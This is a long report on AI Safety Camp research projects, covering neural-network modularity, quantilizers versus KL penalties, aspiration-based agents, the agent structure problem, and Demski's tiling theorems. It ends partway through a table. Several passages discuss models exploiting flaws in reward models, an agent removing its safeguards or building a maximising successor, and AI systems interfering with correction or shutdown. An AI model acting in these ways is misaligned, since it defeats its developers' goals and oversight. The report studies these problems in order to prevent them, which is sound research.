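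The same problem affected the evidence that modern networks are modular. Daniel Filan had co-written papers that used a different score and found modular structure in such networks. According to the team, he told them that when his group repeated the experiments with another measure, the networks were no more modular than chance would predict.

The team wanted a measure based on the information modules send each other. The standard quantity, mutual information, is the number of bits two variables share, but variables can share bits without communicating. If a network receives the result of a coin toss and passes it separately to neurons B and C, the two neurons share one bit even though neither has sent the other anything.

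Subtracting whatever B and C both got from the input does not help, because the input determines everything in a network. By that measure, B can never give C new information. But B's output can still be useful to C, just as being given the prime factors of a huge number saves you a great deal of work even though the number determines them.

To address this, the team proposed intervening on B. You run the network normally and record how often B takes each value. Then you run it again, forcing B to take those values with the same frequencies but regardless of the input, and measure how much C responds. In the coin example C does not respond, so the measure is correctly zero. To score a whole network, they suggested calculating the information exchanged across every possible split into two parts, then dividing the average by the minimum. A high ratio would mean that unusually little information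 crosses at least one split.

They had no proof that this was the right measure and had tried it only on a coin-toss thought experiment. Calculating it exactly for a large network would take an infeasible amount of computation, though they had ideas for approximating it. They were also beginning to doubt that modules are groups of neurons, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

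Other researchers were having similar trouble. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, an independent 2022 paper, calls defining and measuring modularity an open problem. It compares methods that group neurons by how they respond to changes in the input with methods that group them by how they affect the output.

### The ten experiments

By the third post, the team had more theories than it could test, because only one member was writing code for experiments. It published a list, "Ten experiments in modularity, which we'd like you to run!", and offered to help anyone interested. The table gives the results that the team or its readers reported alongside the posts.

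| Proposed experiment | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Train an image network on randomly varying goals with shared subtasks | A reader's small trial found a modest effect |
| Check whether modular solutions tolerate larger changes to their parameters | Yes, in the team's own small networks |
| Repeat the logic-circuit experiment from 2005 | None |
| Penalise connections, especially long ones | None |
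| Use tasks where one step depends on another | None |
| Test whether larger networks are more modular | None |
| Measure modularity before training | None |
| Add random noise to the inputs | None |
| Compare measures of modularity on one simple network | Early signs that two measures disagree |
| Build tools to visualise broad solutions | None |

The reader's trial used pairs of handwritten digits. One set of networks learned to add the two digits, while a second set learned to multiply each digit by a whole number between −8 and 8 and then add the results. The multipliers changed every ten rounds of training, and for the last ten rounds the second set also trained on simple addition. In a perfectly modular network, a separate part would read each digit, so replacing one digit should leave many neurons unaffected.

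The reader therefore replaced one digit and measured how much the neurons' activity changed relative to its overall size. The average was 0.68 for the networks with a fixed goal and 0.55, about 20% lower, for those with varying goals. This fits the team's theory, but there were only about four runs of each kind, and one or two further attempts with varying goals failed to learn anything. The measure would also fall if more of the activity were constant regardless of the digits, and the reader was not satisfied with it either.

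An independent study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used two linked sub-networks that each receive one handwritten digit. They must output one digit or the other depending on whether the two digits have the same parity, so each needs to send the other only whether its own digit is odd. The sub-networks specialised in their own digits only when there were extremely few connections between them. This supports the idea that scarce connections encourage modularity, but mild scarcity may not be enough.

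Publishing the list was an easy way for a remote team to look for help, but the team received little. In its next post, it wrote that it was mainly waiting for basic experimental data before theorising further.

### From broad solutions to interpretability

The team's most developed mathematics is in its fifth post, which is about how far you can change a trained network's parameters before its performance suffers. Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape, in which each setting of the parameters is a location and the loss is its height. A good solution lies at the bottom of a basin. Training may be more likely to find a broad basin than a narrow one, and some researchers think networks in broad basins also do better on new data. If modular solutions have broader basins, that could explain why training produces them.

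The team built on a calculation by Vivek Hebbar. For a network f that fits its data perfectly, and with squared error as the loss, the curvature of the basin depends on a matrix H. Apart from a constant factor, the entry for parameters j and k is

Hⱼₖ = Σₓ (∂f(x)/∂θⱼ)(∂f(x)/∂θₖ).

Each derivative measures how the output for input x changes with one parameter. Where two parameters have the same effect, the basin has a flat direction. Suppose the data consist of x = −1 and x = 1. For the function ax + bx, every entry of H is 2, and the curvatures in the two main directions are 4 and 0. The second is 0 because raising a and lowering b by the same amount doesn't change the output. For ax + b, both curvatures are 2, so there is no flat direction. The team concluded that a basin's breadth depends on the number and size of the independent features a network uses.

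One reader objected that the calculation needs a loss like squared error, and that the team had in effect defined a "feature" as one of these derivatives. That definition is natural for a function like ax + b, but in a deep network the derivatives change with the parameters. A scholar at SERI MATS, a research mentoring programme, later wrote a more rigorous account of this post and Hebbar's, and expressed reservations about both.

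Bushnaq uses the same mathematics in his later work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation where he studies interpretability, or how networks compute their answers. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the problem that many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. They derive the matrix H again, but place it within singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed.

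The theory replaces curvature with the learning coefficient, λ. As ε shrinks, the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, so a low λ means a broad basin. For a single parameter w, λ is 1/2 if the loss is w² and 1/4 if it is w⁴. The curvature of w⁴ is zero at the minimum, as it would be for a completely flat loss, even though w⁴ rises on either side. Twice λ gives an effective number of parameters, which is 1 for w² and 1/2 for w⁴.

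Bushnaq and colleagues adapted this measure to real networks. They compared a changed network's outputs with the original's instead of with the correct answers, because two networks can make the same number of errors while behaving differently. They also kept ε above zero to ignore differences small enough to count as noise.

The paper also offers a possible answer to the camp's question of why training produces modules. Singular learning theory predicts that training favours solutions with more of this freedom in their parameters, and Bushnaq and colleagues gave a heuristic argument that modular networks tend to have more of it. This is the closest the work has come to the selection theorem the camp team wanted, but it is not a proof, and the theory's predictions apply straightforwardly only to networks that have reached the lowest possible loss.

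In a companion paper, Apollo Research tested a method that described the activity in each layer of a network in terms of independent directions, as the camp team had proposed, and discarded directions that made no difference to later layers. In a small network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock), this revealed clusters that matched distinct parts of the calculation. In language models, the connections between layers were only slightly sparser than with a standard method in TinyStories-1M, a very small model, and no sparser in GPT-2 small. The researchers found no modules or interpretable features in either model.

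They suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Their method assumed that this does not happen. Bushnaq then co-wrote *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which splits a network's parameters into simple components and tries to use as few as possible for each input. The paper cites research on freedom in the loss landscape as a direct inspiration. Its method looks for parameters that a network needs on some inputs but not on others. By this point the work shared only a general approach with the camp and no longer addressed the original question about evolution and modularity.

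### Grants and jobs

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports work on problems including AI risk, funded the team to continue after the camp. Griffin was still working with Bushnaq on the Apollo papers two years later. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo and is an author of the 2024 theory paper, had been on a different team in the same edition of the camp. It is unclear whether this had anything to do with Bushnaq's job.

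Arb Research, a consultancy that assessed the camp, used Bushnaq as an example. His career is better evidence that the camp can help someone enter the field than that the team's theory succeeded, since the team never proved a selection theorem and the method that followed failed on language models. The evidence for the camp's effect is also inconclusive, because he was correcting Wentworth's formulas before the camp began and might have reached alignment research by another route. But the project gave him two collaborators and a mentor, and he was still working on its mathematics in 2024.

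## Three successive teams on limiting optimisation, 2023 to 2025

AISC teams worked on soft optimisation in three successive editions, from 2023 to 2025. Soft optimisation means pursuing a goal only to a limited degree, to reduce the harm if the goal is wrong. Jeremy Gillen's team asked when an AI system has good reason to limit its optimisation. Jobst Heitzig's team designed agents that try to meet a target instead of maximising a quantity. Benjamin Kolb's team then tested soft optimisation in working software. Kolb had been on Gillen's team, and Simon Fischer worked with both Gillen and Heitzig.

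### Goodhart's law and quantilizers

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives everyday examples, such as measuring test scores because we care about education. A school that drills its pupils for the test can raise their scores without teaching them much else. The test score is a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what people really want.

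The problem gets worse as a system searches more options, because it becomes more likely to find one that the proxy badly overrates. In Kolb's example, researchers trained a reward model on human judgements of summaries, then trained a language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. The reward model was least reliable on unusual summaries. Under strong optimisation, the top-scoring summaries were ones that people would not have wanted.

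In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed a remedy called the quantilizer. It needs a base distribution that people trust, such as the range of things a human would do in the same situation. The quantilizer ranks the possible actions by their proxy score, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution, and picks among them at random in their original proportions. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base, so for any kind of harm,

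expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the base) / q.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, ten of which each do one unit of harm. Picking at random does 0.01 units of harm on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest scores. Even if all ten harmful plans are among those 100, its expected harm is 10/100, or 0.1, which equals the bound. A maximiser always picks the highest-scoring plan, so if that plan is harmful, it does one unit of harm every time.

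The guarantee holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful or why the proxy overrates them. But it depends on the quality of the base distribution, and it weakens as q shrinks. At q = 0.01 the bound in this example is 1, which rules out nothing. Long tasks are also difficult, because an agent that quantilizes each step separately, with q = 0.1, can make a particular three-step plan up to 1,000 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this, but there are usually far too many plans to compare.

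Before the camp, Gillen had proposed a way to choose q in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, which he wrote at SERI MATS under John Wentworth, the mentor of the camp's modularity team. He suggested that an agent should know how reliable its proxy is and limit its optimisation accordingly, using a statistical bound on the proxy's error to set q.

### When maximising goes wrong

Remmelt Ellen's (2023) round-up, *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp edition 8*, lists Gillen's 2023 project as "Uncertainty -> Soft Optimization". The team planned to study variations on the quantilizer. It instead spent most of its time on the philosophy of agents and on toy examples of Goodhart's law, as Fischer, Kolb and colleagues (2023) explain in *AISC team report*. The team wanted to find out what an agent would have to know, or not know, for maximising expected utility to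 be the wrong procedure.

They wrote the proxy score of an action as its true value plus an error. Even if the errors average zero, choosing the highest score favours actions with positive errors. For example, suppose two plans are both worth 0, and a separate coin toss for each decides whether the proxy overrates or underrates it by 1. Each score is right on average, but the higher of the two averages 0.5, because at least one plan is overrated three times in four.

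An agent that knows how large the errors tend to be can correct for this by maximising the true value it should expect given the score, rather than the score itself. If true values and errors both follow the same bell curve centred on 0, a plan that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. The agent still picks the plan with the highest score, but the plan's true value now matches the agent's estimate on average. The team concluded that Bayesian reasoning beats Goodhart's law in this sense, and that an agent with ideal beliefs has no reason to optimise softly.

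The toy examples show how much the correction depends on the errors. The team first tried a family of bell-shaped curves with thinner or thicker tails (thicker tails make extreme values more common). In most cases the expected true value kept rising with the score. It levelled off or fell only when the errors had tails thicker than those of the true values and at least as thick as those of a Laplace distribution, which fall off exponentially. This agreed with a result Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa had proved.

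In another example, the proxy was much less accurate for some actions than for others. The true values lay between −0.5 and 0.5, while the typical size of the error varied between actions and averaged about 3.3. A very high score therefore almost certainly came from a bad measurement and gave the agent almost no information about the action's value. The best choices had scores only slightly above zero.

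The team called its last variation "Goodhart's rollercoaster". It combined three sources of error with different averages, so the expected true value rose and fell several times as the score increased. Avoiding only the highest scores would not be enough, because some middling scores are misleading too. A quantilizer would have the same trouble, since it assumes that higher-scoring actions are generally better.

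In all these cases the agent knows exactly how the errors are distributed. Fischer and colleagues pointed out that a real agent can only approximate the ideal beliefs, because nobody knows how to specify the right starting beliefs and calculating their consequences takes too much computation. The starting beliefs matter a great deal because the most attractive actions are often unlike anything the designers have data on. When such an agent maximises expected value according to its own beliefs, it is again maximising a proxy, so Goodhart's law still applies. The agent could also form beliefs about how wrong its beliefs are, but those would be approximations too. The team suspected that adding them would not help, because the agent had already used what it knew to form the first set of beliefs.

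Abram Demski had already made much of this argument in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, where he withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats the simplest form of Goodhart's law. He asked why a mixture of roughly correct proxies would be safe to maximise if a single one is not. The discussion under his post gives the example of an agent that thinks its designers want either paperclips or staples, with a 50% chance of each. If value rises in proportion to the number produced, making only paperclips scores as well as making half of each, so the agent has no reason to make both. It would make some of each under the further assumption that the first few are worth more than later ones.

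The team also simulated an agent with "safe" actions, whose scores were close to their true values, and "unsafe" ones, whose scores were mostly noise. The unsafe actions made the expected true value fall at the highest scores. An agent that knew which actions were unsafe could avoid them, but the effect persisted for an agent with only a rough estimate. This persuaded the team that soft optimisers were worth considering. However, the simulation shows only that maximising with wrong beliefs can fail, not that quantilizing with the same beliefs would do better. The team left that comparison for later.

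The team's best guess was that correct starting beliefs would have to include everything the designers know about where the proxy might fail, including rules as basic as not killing people, but they were still confused about what makes such beliefs correct. One reader was more optimistic, thinking that sufficiently cautious beliefs might let researchers prove limits on the damage, and pointed to existing work on "cautious" reinforcement learning.

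As a side result, the team described how quantilizers behave when an action has many dimensions, like the parameters of a neural network. Suppose the loss rises with the square of the distance from the best point, and the quantilizer samples evenly from all points whose loss is below some threshold. In d dimensions, the share of these points with a loss at least 1% below the threshold is 0.99^(d/2). With 1,000 dimensions that is about 0.7%, so the quantilizer almost always picks a point just inside the threshold. The team found something similar in stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. With a constant step size, the parameters hover in a shell around the best solution and rarely get very close to it. The team suggested that soft optimisers of a kind are therefore already in everyday use, though developers usually vary the step size.

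### Agents that aim for a target

Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, wanted to avoid proxy utility functions altogether. A quantilizer still scores actions and treats those with higher scores as better. In *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, Jacobs (2024) explains why Heitzig's team distrusted such scores. People have never agreed on a complete account of what is good. Even if they did, it might be impossible to write it in a form a computer could evaluate, or to check that an AI system was following it.

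The SatisfIA project gives its agents "aspirations", which are constraints on the outcome. Its call for team members gives the example of a robot butler that must make 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C, within ten minutes, for at most $1, with a 95% chance of success. A maximiser would make as much tea as possible, as fast and as cheaply as possible. An agent with an aspiration also differs from a satisficer, which requires a minimum amount but would accept the maximum just as readily.

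Heitzig had begun the work before the camp with Clément Dumas, who spent two months adapting a common learning algorithm to work with targets. In *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, Dumas reported promising results on simple one-step choices and failures in more complex settings. Heitzig then set learning aside and assumed that the agent already has a good model of its world. In spring 2024 about a dozen people worked on the project for a few hours a week through AISC and SPAR.

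Heitzig (2024), in *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, describes the simplest version. The agent has to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a given number. It proceeds as follows:

1. Working backwards from the end of the task, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve after each action.
2. It gives each action its own target. This is the current target if the action's range includes it, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
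3. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current one and another whose target is at or above it, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average come out right.
4. Once it sees the result, it updates its target. If the action's target was a quarter of the way up the action's range, the new target is a quarter of the way up the range now available.

Heitzig illustrates this with an agent that has to buy 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take public transport, which arrives in time on two trips out of three, or stay at home. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. It can therefore average 3 to 6 apples by walking, 2 to 4 by taking public transport and 0 by staying at home.

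If the agent considers walking and staying at home, their targets are 3 and 0, so it walks with probability 5/6. If it considers public transport and staying at home, it always takes public transport, because 2.5 lies within that option's range of 2 to 4. Since 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the agent's new target if it reaches the market is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It then buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. If it arrives too late, it gets nothing, so the overall average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, as required.

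Heitzig proved that this always works if the agent's model predicts the world correctly and the target was achievable at the start. The proof begins at the end of the task, where there is nothing left to achieve, and works backwards. At each earlier point, the random choice gives the right average over actions, and the rescaling preserves that average over the possible results.

The guarantee covers only the average. In the public transport example, the household gets no apples one time in three, three apples half the time and six apples one time in six. That is fine for a weekly errand if apples keep, but not for a task that people can do only once. An agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate could meet its temperature target on average by choosing randomly, with the right probabilities, between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The theorem doesn't rule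 this out, so the safety of the design depends on which two actions the agent considers in step 3.

Step 2 also has the drawback that if an action's range does not include the target, the agent aims for the nearest end of that range and from then on behaves exactly like a maximiser or a minimiser. Rescaling the target instead would make extreme behaviour rarer but the results less predictable. For example, an agent that wants one apple in total, and can buy at most one on each of two days, would end up with none or two half the time, whereas the original method gives it exactly one.

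Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extended the method to several quantities at once in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. For example, a user can ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than €1 each. The achievable averages then form a many-sided shape instead of a range, and this shape can be too complicated to calculate. They therefore used a simpler shape that fits inside it. For two quantities, this is a triangle whose corners are the results of three fixed policies.

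At each step the agent can pick any action as its first candidate. It then picks one balancing action for each corner of the simpler shape, and gives the first candidate the highest probability that keeps the averages within the user's constraints. The paper proves that this meets the constraints whenever they overlap with the simpler shape. The computation per step grows manageably with the number of quantities and does not depend on the number of states. The researchers could not prove how long it takes to find suitable policies for the corners, but in their experiments the number of attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities.

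Safety criteria can guide the agent's free choice of a first candidate. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that leave the agent with little power to disorder its surroundings. They measure this power by the greatest unpredictability, or entropy, that the agent could create from a given state. The measure grows with the agent's options, from 0 if it can end the task in only one way to log 3, or about 1.1, if it can choose among three different endings. They also suggest staying close to what people usually do. They say the agent should only tend to choose actions that do well on these criteria, since maximising any of them would bring back the original problem.

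This project produced the most theory of the three. Its exact theorems show that an agent can carry out a task reliably, in a limited sense, without maximising anything, but they do not show that such an agent is safe. The disorder measure and the other criteria are plausible but unproven suggestions. The guarantee assumes a finite world that the agent models perfectly and in which it never returns to the same state. Jacobs acknowledged in spring 2024 that the project had no clear conclusions yet.

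### Quantilizers against a KL penalty

Kolb was a master's student in artificial intelligence when he proposed his 2025 project, *Scalable Soft Optimization*. He planned to make the comparison that the 2023 team had left for later, between quantilizers and the form of soft optimisation that developers already use when they train language models on human feedback.

That method starts from a reference model and subtracts a penalty from the reward as training moves the model away from it. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best policy under this rule has a simple form:

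new probability of a ∝ (reference probability of a) × e^(r(a)/β),

where r(a) is the proxy reward for response a. A large β keeps the model close to the reference, and a small one lets it optimise harder.

Unlike a quantilizer, this rule puts no fixed limit on how much more likely a response can become. Suppose ordinary responses score between 0 and 3, but one response in a million exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 30. With β = 1, the rule multiplies that response's weight by e^30, or about ten trillion, and the weight of any ordinary response by at most about 20. The fully trained model would exploit the flaw almost every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so once in 100,000 responses, however high the exploit scored. Raising β to 10 would also make the exploit rare, but it would raise the weight of the best ordinary responses by only about 35% relative to the worst.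 To choose β well, developers would need some idea of how large the reward model's errors are.

The two methods converge when the reward is pass or fail. As β shrinks, the policy approaches the reference model restricted to its passing answers. If the reference model passes 10% of the time, that limit is a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The choice of method therefore matters most when scores are graded and a few can be far too high.

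Kolb treated quantilizing as inferring what the agent probably did, given that the total reward exceeded a threshold t. Sampling from the inferred distribution gives a quantilizer, and raising t makes q smaller. A sharp threshold is hard to learn from because near misses count the same as any other failure. Kolb proposed replacing it with a smooth S-shaped curve, σ, and training on log σ(r − t) instead of r. Rewards well below the threshold hardly change, while rewards above it level off. In the example above, with t = 3, a response that scores 30 gets at most twice the weight of one that scores 3, compared with e^27 times under the ordinary rule at β = 1.

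Tasks with many steps raise two further problems. First, the agent has to keep track of its rewards so far, because they affect whether the total will pass the threshold. Second, an agent that copies successful behaviour may copy behaviour that succeeded only by luck. Suppose half of the reference behaviour is taking a job that pays 5, and the other half is buying a lottery ticket that pays 100 one time in 100. With a threshold of 10, only a winning ticket succeeds, so the agent would always buy a ticket, even though the job pays five times as much on average. Kolb planned to build on an existing algorithm that corrects for this in ordinary training, but thought quantilizers would ideally need further corrections.

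He proposed two kinds of test. One would add deliberate flaws to the rewards of classic reinforcement learning environments. The other would train small language models on a reward model's scores and perhaps use a larger reward model to judge the true quality of their responses. Both required a reference policy that behaved sensibly but left room for improvement, and the team had trouble finding suitable cases. It ended up with one multi-step environment and one language-model task in which the model gets a reward for a single response to each prompt. Kolb's team reported that its versions of quantilization outperformed the KL penalty in both.

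This was the first direct evidence from the three projects that quantilizers might work better than the usual method in practice, but it came from only one environment of each kind. The team also had to select tasks with a good reference policy, which favours both methods over plain maximisation and doesn't show what to do when no such policy exists. The result also doesn't test the original quantilizer's guarantee, since the trained versions only approximate it.

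### Objections and replies

Some people think the KL penalty already gives developers what they need. They see it as a more elegant version of quantilization, adopted because language models produced gibberish without it. One reply is that the penalty can fail where a quantilizer would not, as in the example of the reward-model flaw. Developers may also train in several rounds and measure the distance from the latest model each time, which can let the model drift further from the original. Quantilizers share this weakness, since two rounds with q = 0.1, each starting from the result of the last, can make an action 100 times as likely as it was in the original base.

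Soft optimisation may also give up too much. To find a plan that the base distribution would produce only once in a billion tries, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion, which makes its guarantee worthless. SatisfIA answers that most tasks do not call for the best possible result. This is convincing for tea and apples, but less so for companies or governments that compete with each other and gain from every improvement.

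Another objection is that a random choice among adequate plans is safe only if harmful ones are rare, and they may not be when the goal is ambitious. SatisfIA's researchers accepted this, so they added safety criteria instead of relying on randomness alone. They also pointed out that picking at random from all adequate policies would take too much computation in a complex environment.

Limited goals can also be dangerous if they are large enough. An agent trying to make a trillion paperclips, for example, could do enormous damage. The SatisfIA team replied that a system should refuse tasks that conflict with what other people want, and that the most powerful systems might need a human jury to approve their plans. They regarded aspirations as only one possible ingredient of a safe design.

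They said less about delegation. An agent that never maximises anything could still build or hire another system that does, if that were an easy way to meet its target. Jacobs noted that a rule against causing others to maximise might be necessary, but left it out of the project's scope.

SatisfIA's approach also assumes that developers write the decision procedure by hand and keep it separate from the agent's knowledge of the world. In current language models, however, training shapes both together in a single network. Kolb's approach fits existing training methods much better, but it gives up the exact guarantees and keeps the proxy reward that Heitzig wanted to avoid.

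### Who carried on

Fischer was the first author of the 2023 team's report, and the SatisfIA website lists him as a member working on the overall theory. He contributed formal analysis and writing to the 2024 paper. In a separate post on getting satisfactory results from an optimiser you cannot trust, he thanked both Kolb and Heitzig for comments. The teams therefore had some contact beyond sharing members, though they never formed a single group.

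Kolb, a team member in 2023, led a project in 2025 and wrote that the earlier one had inspired his proposal. This is unusually direct evidence that the camp influenced what someone worked on. His interest also came from the master's thesis he was writing on the kind of inference his method uses. He recruited four people, none of them from the two earlier teams.

Heitzig depended less on the camp. He had a permanent research base in Potsdam and started the project with Dumas before the 2024 edition. He also found volunteers through SPAR and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. For the 2024 paper, he supplied the original idea, the method and the software, and supervised the others. The work would very probably have continued without AISC, though perhaps with fewer people to check the proofs and write them up. He still found the format useful enough to return, and *AI Safety Camp 11* lists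 him as a project lead for 2026. It also lists Will Petillo, a video game developer from the SatisfIA team, as the lead of a project on how countries might reach a treaty to pause AI development.

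## Agent foundations teams of 2024 and 2025: agent structure, trust and factored spaces

Researchers already working in agent foundations led three AISC teams in 2024 and 2025. Alex Altair's team asked whether a system that reliably gets results must be built like an agent on the inside. Abram Demski's team studied when an agent would choose to leave its future self unchanged. Matthias Mayer's team worked on a theory of which quantities depend on the same underlying factors.

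### From agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure

Scott Garrabrant raised Altair's question in a short 2019 post. John Wentworth gave his own version in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and offered a bounty for progress. An answer would be another selection theorem, the kind of result the modularity team had been looking for.

A member of Altair's team explained the difference between behaviour and structure in *When does external behaviour imply internal structure*, using the sequence 1, 11, 21, 1211, 111221. You can see that the numbers keep growing and always end in 1 without knowing what produces them. The rule is to read the previous number aloud, so 1211 is read as "one 1, one 2, two 1s", which gives 111221. But a computer that stored the list and printed it would behave the same way without using the rule.

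Agents steer the world towards particular outcomes in many different environments. Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes a possible structure behind this behaviour. A world model starts uninformed and improves with observations. A planning module proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results. A representation of the agent's values determines which result the agent prefers. An ideal utility maximiser would have all three parts, but Altair also wanted to include the much larger class of systems that work in roughly this way and still perform well.

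The question matters for arguments about dangerous AI. In many of these, people describe a worrying kind of model, such as one that schemes against its developers, and then reason informally about how common such models are among those that training could produce. Altair hoped to replace these "counting arguments" with mathematical ones. If good performance guaranteed a certain internal structure, researchers could learn something about a model's internals without inspecting them.

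Altair's formal setting consists of a policy and an environment. At each step, the policy receives an observation, updates its memory and outputs an action. The environment then changes its state and produces the next observation. For simplicity, every observation and action is either 0 or 1. The policy receives only the observations, but its score depends on the environment's full state. As in AIXI, the policy stands outside its environment. Altair accepted this because an embedded version seemed substantially harder.

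The next step is to run every policy in every environment for t steps, give each policy π an overall score perf(π, t), and discard those that score less than r. The environments have to be varied, or policies that rely on simple tricks will pass. If they are all mazes without loops, for example, a policy can always get out by keeping to the left-hand wall, which requires no model of the maze and no planning.

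Even with varied environments, a lookup table is an obvious counterexample. For any policy that performs well, a table can list what the policy does after every possible sequence of observations. The table behaves exactly like the original policy, so it gets the same score, but it has no world model, planner or values.

The table's weakness is its size. With two possible observations at each step, there are about a million different sequences after 20 steps, and after 300 there are more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Altair therefore proposed a limit, n, on the length of a policy's description. The policies that remain are

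POL(t, r, n) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n}.

This filter excludes the table itself, but a shorter program that produces the same behaviour can pass. Altair hoped that whatever makes the program shorter would turn out to be agent structure. The length limit n must be at least the length of a genuine agent, or it would exclude agents too.

The length limit doesn't exclude the left-hand-wall rule, which is shorter than any planner. Only the variety of environments can exclude tricks like that. The central question is whether the two requirements together exclude everything except agents. Altair also suggested requiring robustness instead of brevity. A table fails in any situation it has no row for, whereas an agent may be able to work out what to do.

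The result he wanted would put a number on this. Let struct(π) be a policy's degree of agent structure, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent, and let δ be how far the policy's performance falls short of the ideal. The theorem would supply a function ε such that every remaining policy satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n).

If ε came to 0.1 for a particular network, the network would have at least 0.9 on the scale of agent structure. You could work this out from its size, how long it had run and how well it had done. The inequality is trivially true if ε is always 1, so the theorem is useful only if ε shrinks towards 0 as policies run for longer and come closer to ideal performance. (Altair's formula has δ growing instead of shrinking, apparently a slip left over from an earlier version that used r.)

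The team proved no such theorem. Altair wrote that three months was too short to find and prove one. He wrote that he did not yet have even a conjecture, which would need definitions precise enough to make it true or false, because he had specified only what kind of input and output most of the functions should have. He also listed other forms a theorem might take, including that policies with above-average performance have at least some agent structure and that successful policies contain a model of their environment. He thought a disproof would be just as exciting, since it would show that something quite unlike an agent can perform well across environments.

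The hardest part is defining struct. If researchers defined agent structure as whatever produces good performance, the theorem would be trivially true. A useful definition has to depend on how a policy is built and still cover planners in unfamiliar forms, such as one spread across millions of parameters. The modularity team had struggled with the simpler task of measuring whether a network has separate parts. Altair's formulation shows which definitions are missing but doesn't make them much easier to find.

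*Agent structure problem*, a wiki page from Altair's research group, Dovetail, still describes the problem as a "pre-formal conjecture". The page presents the camp post as the group's own version of the problem and refers readers to that post for a more rigorous treatment.

### When an agent trusts its successor

SatisfIA's researchers had left open the possibility that an agent which never maximises anything might build another system that does. Demski's project was about the general problem that an AI system's safeguards are of little use if the system would remove them given the chance or create a successor without them.

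In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity and a particular set of possible modifications. The two can be the same agent at different times. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them in its later selves, so that they repeat over time like tiles across a floor.

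The same definition covers several problems in AI safety. Humans want to know when they can trust an AI system's decisions. They also want the system to trust them, in the sense that it doesn't interfere when they decide to correct it or shut it down. And a theory of rational choice is arguably flawed if it implies that its followers should adopt a different theory.

Research on tiling began in 2013 with agents that act only on what they can prove. Such an agent might try to approve a successor that uses the same axioms, on the grounds that whatever the successor proves must be true. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent system of the usual kind cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so the agent cannot fully trust even an exact copy of itself. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with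 probabilities, but he did not prove that such agents would trust their successors. Demski's paper tries to prove that they would.

It uses updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. In the standard example, counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $10. If it lands tails, he gives you $100, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after heads.

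Once you have seen heads, you only lose money by paying, so you should refuse according to the most common decision theories. But before the toss, someone who would pay gains $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10), while someone who would refuse gains nothing. An agent that expected to refuse would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay, whereas a UDT agent has no need to because it would pay anyway.

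One version of the theory, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. The other, UDT 1.0, chooses each response separately, which can leave an agent unable to coordinate with itself. In Demski and colleagues' example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks it has less than a one-third chance of pressing green on the other occasion, it will prefer red and may end up with $5 instead of $10.

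In the paper's first theorem, Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, provided the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it came to do it. In a fair world, any self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart that produces the same outward behavior without self-modification. The proof takes only a few lines, but they found the result unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy in advance in a single calculation, so there is no later decision for the agent to trust, and no real agent could plan its response to every situation at once.

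They wanted a result consistent with what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, which says that an agent should not need to predict exactly what its successor will do in order to trust it. If you could predict every move of a better chess player, you could play as well yourself. UDT 1.0 fits the principle better because the agent makes each decision only when it faces it. The second theorem covers UDT 1.0, but it assumes that the agent never has trouble coordinating with itself. The paper criticises this assumption as bold and unjustifiable, since it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

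The third theorem, the main one, uses five more detailed assumptions to show that a UDT 1.0 agent also never strictly prefers to modify itself.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and cannot force another modification. |
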